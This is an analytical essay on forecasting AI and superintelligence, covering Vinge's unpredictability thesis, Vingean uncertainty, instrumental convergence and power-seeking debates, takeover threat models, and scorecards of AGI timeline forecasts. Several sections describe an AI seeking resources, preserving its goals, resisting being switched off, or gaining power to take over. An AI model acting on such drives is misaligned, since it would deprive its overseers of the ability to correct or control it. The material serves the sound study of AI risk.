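Many forecasts give a date for AGI, or for when AI starts to transform the economy. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that for people trying to reduce the danger, the day they lose most of their ability to do so matters more. Two of his three examples do not require AGI.

| Kokotajlo's example | Does AGI exist? | Why it is already too late |
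|---|---|---|
| A developer has AGI in confinement | Yes | Nobody can align it, and rivals will soon release their own |
| Weaker AI spreads through the economy | No | Too many people are making money from it to allow a slowdown |
| AI tools for persuasion divide the public | No | Governments and AI projects no longer take warnings seriously |

In the first example, AI might need years to conquer the world, and people would still appear to be in charge until then. In the other two, the decisive loss is political. AGI would then be created as a result of passing the point of no return, so anyone who waited for AGI before acting would be too late.

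Economic statistics may not give much warning either. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo explains that better AI can lead to both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two require different abilities and take different amounts of time. To speed up the whole economy, AI probably has to be cheap enough to replace workers everywhere, and companies have to build factories and robots. But a single system that costs a million dollars a day could be enough to guide a political faction. If that system appeared in year three and the faction won power within a year, people might lose control in year four. Even if AI that could transform industry had existed since year one, it might not affect growth until year six.

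Kokotajlo allows that events could happen in a different order. The point of no return could come years after growth accelerates, or AGI could exist for a long time while people remained able to control it. He adds that influence would probably fade gradually, and that this may already have begun. This makes his idea hard to test, because nobody can directly observe that an outcome has become unavoidable. People who wrongly believed it had might give up while they could still change it.

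Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up noticeably only around 1850. Someone who tracked only output would have missed the conquest of much of the world. He thinks that by 1700 people elsewhere could do little to stop Europe's rise.

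Later history suggests that this was a point of no return for only some peoples. Japan kept its independence, industrialised and defeated Russia in 1905, and most of the colonies in Asia and Africa became independent in the thirty years after 1945. Many peoples of the Americas had lost most of their population and land to disease and conquest, and no later change of government could restore them.

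## The argument that nothing can be foreseen after superhuman intelligence

Predictions that AI will take control, or that somebody will use it to keep one set of values in place for a million years, are about a world with minds far more capable than ours. Vernor Vinge thought people could not make such predictions. If he was right, nobody can know, however much research they do, whether superhuman AI would cure every disease or kill everyone.

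Vinge never set his argument out formally, but it has three premises:

1. Once superhuman minds exist, they will drive progress and so decide what the world becomes.
2. To know what a mind will do, one must be at least as intelligent as it is.
3. People are less intelligent than superhuman minds.

If superhuman minds will drive progress, and it takes equal intelligence to know what a mind will do, then people cannot know what the world will become. People are less intelligent than superhuman minds by definition, and many critics were willing to suppose that such minds would drive progress, so most of the dispute has been about whether knowing what a mind will do takes equal intelligence.

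### The wall and the goldfish

Vinge approached the problem as a novelist. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology could do, and they had once been able to set their strangest civilisations millions of years ahead. In his 1993 essay, Vinge said these writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future.

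A novelist's difficulty is weak evidence about forecasting, because a novel needs much more detail than a forecast. A novelist has to know what the characters want, fear and talk about, while a forecaster may only want to know whether there will be any people. Some novelists have tried to depict this future anyway. In *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012), an interview for a Wired podcast, Vinge praised Charles Stross's *Accelerando* for following events from the 2010s to the 2070s, though he recalled Stross saying that the account of the 2070s was no longer a serious guess.

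In the same interview, Vinge gave the fullest version of his favourite analogy. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the present, someone could explain the modern world to him and he would catch up in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Earlier inventions had consequences that nobody expected, but people could understand them once they happened. Vinge thought people faced with superhuman minds would be in the goldfish's position.

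In a 1995 Wired interview, archived by Elon University, Vinge said that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point". He later told Blaschke, in an interview for the magazine Strange Horizons, that the world afterwards was unknowable "to people on our side of the singularity", which leaves open the possibility that people who cross over could understand it. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), an interview recorded in 2008, Vinge recalled the roboticist Hans Moravec telling him that the change would be perfectly intelligible to anyone taking part, and adding, "I intend to ride that curve." Vinge conceded that his claim might not matter much if people became smarter along the way. But this is little help to anyone deciding now, because people who come to understand that world later cannot explain it to us in advance.

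Understanding something is also different from foreseeing it. Twain could have understood the internet, and he even imagined something like it in an 1898 story about a device that lets people watch events anywhere in the world over the telephone network. But he could not have foreseen most of the twenty-first century, even though no superhuman mind helped create it.

### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

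In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. He was arguing against "historicism", the belief, which he attributed to Marxists among others, that scientific methods can reveal the future course of history.

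Popper thought the growth of knowledge was unpredictable because nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. An engineer in 1900 who predicted exactly how a transistor works would already have invented it. Popper regarded this argument as a proof. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his view that his earlier arguments, most of them developed by 1935, showed only that historicism was a poor method.

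The proof only rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance. People can sometimes still predict how much difference future discoveries will make. When Gordon Moore made the prediction now called Moore's law in 1965, nobody knew how engineers would achieve the doublings. They continued for decades, though more slowly than he first expected.

New knowledge also leaves many things unchanged. Popper said that his argument applied only as far as the growth of knowledge affects events, and he had no objection to conditional predictions, such as that a low enough price ceiling will cause a shortage. (Mises Wire, a free-market economics site, mentions the objection that Marx described tendencies and not certainties, in which case Popper was wrong to count him as a historicist.)

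Popper's limit applies to any mind that tries to predict its own future discoveries, however intelligent that mind is. It applied to Twain's contemporaries and would apply to a superintelligence too, so it gives no reason to expect prediction to become impossible at the moment when superhuman minds appear. But forecasts would probably go out of date sooner. If new knowledge is what makes forecasts go out of date, and superhuman minds made a century's discoveries in a year, a forecast that used to last ten years would last about five weeks.

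### The debate of 1998

According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine the idea properly. Robin Hanson therefore invited 34 people, including I. J. Good and Moravec, to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed by email for two weeks. The group mostly accepted that machines could match humans, which Vinge was used to people doubting, but objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

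Hanson thought Vinge had put goldfish, people and superhumans on a single ladder of intelligence, on which nobody can understand anyone much higher up. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot understand anything abstract, whereas humans have general language, which lets them describe almost anything, including minds unlike their own. Hanson pointed out that researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers within a few years of taking them seriously, and that groups of people already manage systems too complex for any one member. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead people looked, as it always had, with no point beyond which they could foresee nothing.

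Another participant, Damien Sullivan, compared humans and superhumans to computers with different amounts of memory. The computer with more memory can handle bigger problems, and do so faster, but both do the same kind of thing.

Hanson and Sullivan described what people could eventually understand, which may be too late to count as foresight. With enough paper and time, a person can carry out any calculation a computer can. But at one step per second, a billion steps would take a person more than 31 years, while a phone can do them in about a second. The backlog of AI-generated mathematics is a milder case, because mathematicians can work through it, though slowly.

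#### What insects know about people

Hal Finney, the programmer who also argued with Hanson about growth, saw a weakness in the comparison with lower animals. Insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand people is unsurprising. But evolution has given them a rough model of the world, and it often works quite well for dealing with humans. A butterfly avoids people as it avoids other large animals, which is the right response because some people are trying to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive around humans. Insects can predict hardly anything that people do, but they can predict some of what matters to insects. Finney thought people might do as well with superhumans.

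This is less comforting than it sounds, because pesticides matter to insects too, and insects could not foresee them. Insect populations survive such surprises largely by breeding. After years of sweet poisoned bait, some cockroach populations evolved a dislike of glucose, which could spread only because so many of the cockroaches that liked it had died. People would presumably want to adapt without so many deaths.

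#### Predicting by ruling things out

The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested that an event is predictable to some degree whenever people have reason to think some outcomes are more likely than others. For example, nobody could be certain beforehand who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but the evidence strongly favoured Clinton over Dole.

By this standard, ruling something out is also a prediction. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely futures, and an argument from physics rules out 900 of them. The chance of guessing the right one is still only 1 per cent, but identifying it now takes about seven yes-or-no questions instead of about ten, so roughly a third of the uncertainty is gone.

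Nielsen thought people could find many such limits without knowing what future machines would look like. Relativity, for example, gives good reason to think that no signal can travel faster than light. In 1982 physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Even a superintelligence would have to work within these limits, unless people have misunderstood the physics. But such limits are very little help in predicting how people would live, and Nielsen wasn't sure anyone could say much about future politics or economics.

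Bostrom made bolder predictions. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and he predicted that if several superintelligences competed, economics would explain some of their behaviour. He accepted that people might be unable to imagine what it would feel like to live in such a world, and that in this sense superhumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. But he did not think this would stop people from making useful predictions about what superhumans would do.

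Yudkowsky, then a teenager, came closest to defending the claim that nothing can be foreseen after superhuman intelligence. He argued that people's ordinary expectations rest on evolution, everyday physics or game theory, and that none of these would still be a guide. He refused to say what life would be like after the singularity, but in the same comment he predicted that human civilisation would not survive it and imagined the Earth and the Sun turned into computing equipment.

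#### What follows if nothing can be known

Anders Sandberg complained that people used unknowability to end discussions, much as believers do when they say that something is the will of God. He also said that the idea made many of the people who used it feel helpless. Hanson added that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to look further. These complaints about how people used the claim are fair, but they don't show that it is false, and if nothing can be known about a subject, it is reasonable to end the discussion.

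Bostrom's objection is a bigger problem for Vinge. If people could know nothing about the world after superintelligence, they would have no reason to try to make its arrival go well, because they could not tell which actions would help. A laboratory would have no grounds to think that testing its system for a year would turn out better in the long run than releasing it tonight. So anyone who recommends caution because the future is unknowable is still predicting that caution would improve the odds. Vinge assumed something similar when he wrote that people could set the initial conditions so that events went less badly.

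### Vinge's milder claim

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He fell back on the weaker claim that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before, which he still thought was very credible, although his intuition favoured the strong version. He had also begun to take seriously a less exotic picture of superhuman minds. The self-aware part of such a mind might be no deeper than a person's, and most of its extra ability might lie in what people would call intuition, an unconscious process that coordinates vast amounts of information and passes the results to the self-aware part. Such a mind would be fairly easy to imagine, but its decisions might still be hard to predict because nobody, perhaps not even the mind itself, could trace where its hunches came from.

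In *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), a message to the email discussion, Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he noted that Vinge for some reason still liked the word. Hanson thought most thoughtful people would agree that the world might be very hard to imagine after another billion years of technological progress. But Vinge thought a comparable change was likely within a few years of superhuman AI, and Hanson wanted to hear an argument for that.

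He didn't get one. *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998), sent nine days later, restates the milder claim and adds that this claim places no restriction on what the world would be like afterwards. Vinge wrote that he enjoyed speculating about that world, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. Hanson conceded defeat the same day. He had organised the debate because he believed Vinge had a specific idea people could examine. He now concluded that the idea was only that superhumans would bring big changes, and that Vinge held dramatic opinions about the timing but would not defend them.

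Hanson had a point, because the milder claim is hard to test. Vinge did not say how one would measure whether progress had become less understandable. One could compare how long specialists need to understand discoveries made by AI and by people, but a difficult human proof can also take years to check.

Vinge used stronger wording in later interviews. In 2008 he told Orban that he favored the event horizon view more strongly than most people. Some years later he told Education Futures that "singularity" was a very good term for "vast and unknowable change".

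### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has since defended unpredictability more rigorously. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) contains a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. That person could then make the same decisions, and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can do this. (Someone could run a second copy of the system and watch what it did, but then the copy would be doing the predicting.)

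Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a smarter system will take, even if they know its goals. The proof shows only that a person's predictions must sometimes fail, so it doesn't rule out someone having a 99.9 per cent chance of foreseeing each decision. But even rare failures may be enough to make a system unsafe. If the errors are independent, that person has only a 37 per cent chance of predicting a thousand decisions correctly.

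Yampolskiy doesn't treat the future as unknowable. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a hundred years at 99.9 per cent. That forecast conflicts with the claim that nothing can be foreseen after superhuman intelligence. It is compatible with his proof, though, because a person can be unsure what an opponent will do and still be sure how the game will end, as when a beginner plays chess against a grandmaster.

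Vinge's argument can be repaired in the same way. Predicting everything a mind will do may well require equal intelligence, but a less intelligent mind can still predict some of it. A dog can predict that its owner will come home at six o'clock without understanding what an office is. If the premise is only that people cannot predict everything a superhuman mind will do, the conclusion is only that they cannot foresee everything about the world after superhuman intelligence, which has been true of every century. The strong claim therefore fails, but the milder claim of 1998 still holds, because superhuman minds would probably make discoveries faster than people could follow, and some of their reasons might be too complicated for anyone to check.

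How much people could foresee after the creation of a superintelligence would depend largely on whether they knew its goals. They could predict Bostrom's "tracks" from the creators' values only if the creators gave the superintelligence the values they intended. As of 2026, developers still cannot reliably tell whether an AI system has the values they meant to give it.

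## What can be predicted about an agent more capable than its observer

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Its builders could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. By Yampolskiy's reasoning, they could not have predicted all its moves either, because then they could have played as well as it did. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) explain in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that although the builders gave up the ability to predict particular moves, they had good reason to be confident that the moves would steer the game towards a win.

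Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure what it will achieve. The term comes from the entry *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment.

The limit on predicting a smarter agent's moves applies only in domains too complicated for perfect play, and only to people working without a machine (Arbital, *Vinge's Principle*). A person could not avoid the limit by following Deep Blue's program by hand, because at one position a second they would need more than a thousand years to work out a single chess move.

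In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He can predict this without a map or even knowing where they started, but he does need to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans competently and knows the city. If the friend secretly wanted him to stay, Yudkowsky would miss his flight even though the friend could find the way just as well.

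### RandomBlue

Suppose an amateur playing against Deep Blue tries to guess each of its moves. The amateur gives a 90 per cent chance to the moves that look sound and 10 per cent to those that look like blunders. These odds are right, since Deep Blue plays an apparent blunder about one time in ten. Now replace Deep Blue with RandomBlue, Arbital's imaginary program that draws each move at random from the amateur's odds. The amateur should make the same forecast for the next move of either program, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

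Over forty moves, each program makes about four apparent blunders. Deep Blue makes them where the move is actually strong and the amateur has overlooked why. RandomBlue makes them anywhere, so most really are blunders. The amateur knows that Deep Blue's choices depend on features of the position that an amateur can't see, but can't express this in the odds for a single move. Someone who could work out every consequence of the rules would see which apparent blunders were strong and adjust the odds accordingly.

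When Deep Blue plays a move that the amateur thought unlikely, it has therefore probably found something good, and the amateur's prospects are worse than they seemed, whereas if RandomBlue plays the same move, the amateur can expect to win sooner. The Future of Life Institute gives a real example from Go, in which human professionals thought the program AlphaGo was making mistakes. Someone who expects one move and sees AlphaGo play another should usually conclude that they misjudged one of the two.

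This advice can mislead. In the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue made a rook move that seemed to have no purpose. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, later said that a bug had made it choose at random. Kasparov reportedly took the move as a sign of very deep calculation, which would have been a reasonable inference if Deep Blue had chosen the move in its usual way. The AI systems of 2026 present the same difficulty because their abilities are uneven. When such a system does something odd, an observer who doesn't know how good it is at that task can't tell whether the behavior reflects skill or error.

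### What an observer can know without knowing the moves

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers managed to give it a particular goal, observers can expect it to pursue that goal resourcefully. If it began as a detailed copy of a human brain, it might keep that person's motives, though copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them. Even if observers know nothing about its final goals, they may be able to infer some of the means it would use.

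The last possibility depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for almost any end. Bostrom's candidates include survival, keeping one's present goals, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine built only to count the grains of sand on Boracay would count more if nobody switched it off. Bostrom thinks such forecasts become more useful as the agent becomes more intelligent, because it is more likely to notice what would help it.

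Philosophers have recently challenged this argument. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that a thing can be worth having without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve many of his goals, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. He then imagines a superintelligence with desires picked at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices it would make more often than chance. He finds a bias towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires and having more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. For example, an agent that only wanted to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first.

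Gallow concedes that some of his results depend on which decisions the agent faces, so a model with different decisions might give Bostrom more support. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), however, reject even the bias towards preserving goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so never fails to pursue a goal it has. This argument is least convincing when the agent can see the change coming, because it still has the old goal then and could act to protect it.

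Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three easily confused claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, they permanently disempower humanity. Predictions of catastrophe require the last claim, which is much stronger than the others. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

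In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proves that on some definitions of power, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose more power than less. But he also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options. For example, in a lottery with ten possible outcomes, these definitions can't determine whether an agent has more power when it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or when it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

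| Kind of agent | Chance of an outcome it likes if it rules one out | Chance if it triples one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: likes nine of the ten | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please: likes only one | 11% | 25% |

An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent this is can't predict which option it would prefer, even by assuming that it will seek power. Tarsney thinks this assumption is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Nearly every agent would find such power attractive unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt required great sacrifices. Unfortunately, this makes the assumption least useful for ordinary AI systems, on which people could safely test it, and most useful for a system that could take over.

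Some researchers have begun to look for such tendencies anyway. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as something that happens only under certain conditions, and examines successive versions of the language model OLMo-3. Each version answers six kinds of test, and a second model scores the answers for reasoning that favours goals such as self-preservation. The method measures what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do.

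#### Competition and physical limits

Competition allows forecasts about which agents will become common, rather than what each of them will choose. Suppose that only one AI system in a hundred seeks resources, that these systems double every year, and that the others never increase. After ten years, the resource seekers make up 91 per cent of the total. Gallow's random desires might describe the population at the start but not at the end. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to reveal fairly little about agents in a crowded world where nobody can hope for absolute power. He could be right about most individual agents at first, even if the few exceptions gradually became the majority. However, the calculation assumes that nobody stops the resource seekers from multiplying, and their owners, rivals and governments would all have reasons to try.

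The physical limits that Nielsen used to rule out futures also apply to an agent whatever it wants. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so no intelligence on Earth could steer a robot there quickly enough to catch a falling cup. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* adds that a superintelligence's inventions might look familiar because it would design them around the same physical laws. In Arbital's example of a giant alien machine, someone who found superconducting cables inside could guess that they carried electric power without knowing what the machine was for.

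### Bostrom's tracks

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom extended this kind of reasoning to the whole future. He argued that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to make the world conform to its values. Each set of values that its makers might plausibly give it therefore defines an end state, in which matter is arranged to maximise whatever those values favour. He called the courses that lead to these end states "tracks" and the idea itself the track hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a forecaster needs only a list of the values that influential people are likely to hold when someone builds the first superintelligence, and that list might be fairly short.

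Bostrom cautioned that even if forecasters knew which values would win, they might not be able to work out what would best satisfy those values. For example, it is hard to say what a universe with the greatest possible amount of pleasure would look like. He also cautioned that the makers of a superintelligence might give it values they had not intended.

In 1998 he treated this accident as the result of a serious mistake, and so as something one could leave out when describing the normal case. His 2012 paper explicitly limits the forecast to cases where the designers can give the system a goal that it stably pursues. Developers still can't reliably tell whether they have done that, so the accident may well be the normal case.

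The 2012 paper also gives reasons why a superintelligence might deliberately change its own final goals. For instance, if others could inspect its goals, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that they would trust it enough to make deals. Such a change could alter the world's course, though perhaps only slightly, because the agent would make it to serve its original goals.

### Why chess is an easy case

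Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program, and they knew that every game would end in a win, a draw or a loss. Forecasters of AGI know neither what its goal would be nor the full range of possible outcomes.

Suppose observers are 60 per cent sure that an AI system has the goal its makers intended, and that a system with this goal would achieve it 90 per cent of the time. Ignoring lucky accidents, they should give the intended result a 54 per cent chance. If a more capable system succeeded 99 per cent of the time, that chance would rise only to 59 per cent, and no further gain in capability could raise it above 60 per cent. Greater capability makes the result more predictable only to someone who knows the goal, and it also makes the system better at achieving a goal that nobody intended.

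Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an aircraft engineer who assures everyone that a new plane is very safe but has no idea whether it will fly by flapping its wings or filling itself with helium. They doubt that anyone could give a better guarantee for a general intelligence that has to solve problems its designers never thought of. Nobody could check everything such a system might do, so a safety check would have to examine what it was trying to do.

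Many AI systems may not pursue a single goal. Thorstad notes that arguments for instrumental convergence often assume an agent that optimises its goals, and that it isn't obvious AI systems are like this. He asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and prevent suffering. A chatbot's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how it would act, but a system that really had only that aim would have had no reason to object. To predict a system that weighs many aims against one another, observers have to know how much weight it gives each one. If its aims also drift, as they did in the simulated hedge fund, even observers who knew them at the start would later make wrong predictions.

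How much an observer can predict also depends on the domain. At noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, and the person could foresee much of its play. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that this changes if the machine can affect anything outside the game. It might turn some of its circuits into a radio transmitter, get onto the internet and pay a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. In the real world, people may also fail to recognise a good plan. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would have understood a scheme to bring in cold river water, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work.

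### Pinball and the limits of any predictor

Some things are unpredictable to every observer. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, describes a simplified pinball table. Three disks of radius *R* = 2 centimetres stand in a triangle, a distance *L* = 5 centimetres apart. The ball bounces among them without friction, and the player tries to keep it there for as long as possible.

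Imagine two balls travelling side by side, a tiny distance *d* apart. They hit the first disk at slightly different points, and because the disk is curved, its surface faces a slightly different direction at each point. The difference in angle is at least *d/R*. Bouncing off the disk doubles it to 2*d/R*, and by the time the balls have travelled the distance *L* to the next disk, they are at least 2*Ld/R* apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the gap by at least

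2L/R = (2 × 5)/2 = 5

After *N* bounces, the gap is at least 5^N times its starting size. An error the width of an atom, about a ten-millionth of a millimetre, grows to 0.04 millimetres after eight bounces and to 24 millimetres after twelve, which is more than the radius of a disk. A ball that should have hit the centre of the next disk might then miss it.

Better instruments help little. A player who can place the ball to within a thousandth of a millimetre loses track of it at the seventh bounce, and one who can place it ten thousand times more precisely, to within an atom's width, loses track at the twelfth. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents going much further, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its speed less certain. Greater intelligence doesn't help either, since the geometry is already simple.

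A superintelligence would therefore be unable to foresee some consequences of its own actions. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives another example, the weather, which can be predicted only about two weeks ahead, but argues that such limits would not prevent a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. Pinball somewhat supports this view. Heninger notes that professionals avoid the parts of the table where the ball moves chaotically. They catch it with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them.

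A comment on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* adds that the better an agent can control events, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts. The F-16 fighter jet, for example, is unstable by design, and small disturbances would soon send it out of control if its computers did not keep correcting them, which they can do without forecasting the next gust of wind. But control requires a chance to make corrections. A superintelligence that released a self-copying machine it could not recall would have to rely on its forecast. If the consequences were chaotic, that forecast might be no better than ours.

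Control can also make the world easier for others to predict. A river below a dam flows more steadily than a wild river, and anyone who knows what the dam's operators want can forecast its flow fairly well. A superintelligence might make large parts of the world more predictable in this way, but only to those who knew its goals.

### Predicting a large change without knowing what it will be

The futurist David Wood defines the singularity as a radical break in history whose outcomes are practically impossible to foresee. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he argues that one can consistently predict such a break without being able to foresee its outcomes. If a terrorist connected a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depended on random radioactive decay, nobody could predict when it would explode, but anyone could predict that the explosion would be devastating. One could also predict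 anguished discussion on social media afterwards, but not what legislators would do.

The argument is sound, but people know how much damage a nuclear bomb does because they have exploded many of them, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. The prediction that a superintelligence would change the world enormously is based on its capability and on the assumption that it would have the power to use that capability. Narayanan and Kapoor think people could withhold this power, in which case the change might be much smaller than Wood expects.

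If a superintelligence did have such power, people could be like someone watching an even chess game between two beginners, knowing that a world champion is about to take over for one of them but not which one. The spectator can be almost certain that the game will end in a crushing win, which was far from certain before, but has only an even chance of naming the winner. After a few more moves, it would probably be obvious which side the champion was playing, but by then the other player might already be in a losing position.

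## How forecasts of AI and its effects have fared

People have been forecasting AI for decades, and many of their predictions can now be checked, although those about a world with superintelligence cannot yet be. The predictions covered how capable AI would be overall, when it would gain a particular ability such as solving olympiad problems, and how it would affect jobs, growth and the rest of society. Forecasters have had more success with some of these than with others.

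### Overall capability

A single test of AI soon stops being useful for comparing the best models, because they get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that avoids this problem by combining nearly forty benchmarks into one scale.

Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 models that set records between then and June 2026. Extending that line to 9 November 2026 gives a forecast of about 168, with a 90 per cent chance that a new record would fall between 164 and 174. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that day, scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The forecast was six points too low, which is about five months of progress at the trend rate.

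If the trend still held, a score that high would occur by luck about one time in twenty. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score about a week later, which makes luck less likely. But Epoch's margin of error for recent leading models is about three points either way, so the trend may not have changed.

The straight line is also less impressive than it looks, because Epoch drew it after the fact. Models without reasoning had improved by only about 6 points a year. Someone who extended the line for those models from September 2024 would have expected about 146 in November 2026 and been 28 points too low, which is more than four years of progress at the old rate. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, a separate Epoch AI analysis, dates the change to April 2024 and estimates gains of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after, but cautions that the scores from before 2023 are very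 uncertain. On either account, overall capability was easy to forecast as long as nobody found a better way to build models, but extrapolation did not show that someone was about to find one.

Such trends also depend on measurements that are less reliable than they look on a graph. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, found that new versions of a benchmark don't always keep the old scale, that testers change their procedures, and that a few sources supply many of the observations. One organisation's mistake could therefore mislead forecasters who believe their evidence is independent.

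### Dates for AGI

Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, a window with four years left. He took seriously the possibility that it would not, and in 2007 gave a talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* If superhuman AI does arrive by 2030, his forecast will have been far better than Good's guess of 1978, though a 25-year window is easier to get right than a single year.

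The middle of Vinge's window was about 24 years after he wrote, which is typical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts have tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever asked. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. This was 13 years earlier than the median answer to the same question in 2022, but still 24 years away.

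The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a similar forecast from a survey in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, again 24 years away. The definition was demanding, since a system had to outperform the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Even so, the expected date has moved back as fast as time has passed, which suggests that forecasters are relying more on habit than on evidence.

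Forecasts can depend more on how a question is worded than on what the experts know. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers they surveyed when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, instead of every *task*, and the median answer was 2116 instead of 2047. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see why machines would need another 69 years.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), from the same institute, described the views of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. It reported that they gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance, but the experts had actually been predicting what other panellists would say in 2030. An expert could expect 23 per cent of the panel to call progress rapid and still think it almost certain that those panellists would be wrong. The institute revised its description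 after readers objected, as the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* shows.

Forecasters who follow AI closely often change their minds about when AGI will arrive. In 2025 many of them moved their predicted dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026). Frequent changes make sense if the evidence keeps changing, but they are a reason not to plan around any one date.

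### The *AI 2027* scorecard

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it describes events month by month and gives numbers. In the scenario, AI automates coding early in 2027, and superintelligence follows later that year.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project's first assessment of its AI 2027 scenario, estimates that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, so that a year of real progress covered about eight months of the scenario. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion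 predicted.

The 65 per cent figure depends on the method of averaging. The AI Futures Project took an average for each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then combined the categories. Averaging the fifteen predictions individually gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power.

By August the group had raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. Coding would be fully automated in the middle of 2027 if progress continued at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The scenario's largest numerical error was greatly overestimating how preoccupied the public would be with AI. It also predicted that the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects into one by mid-2026, which apparently had not happened. But its prediction that Chinese models would be roughly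 six months behind was about right.

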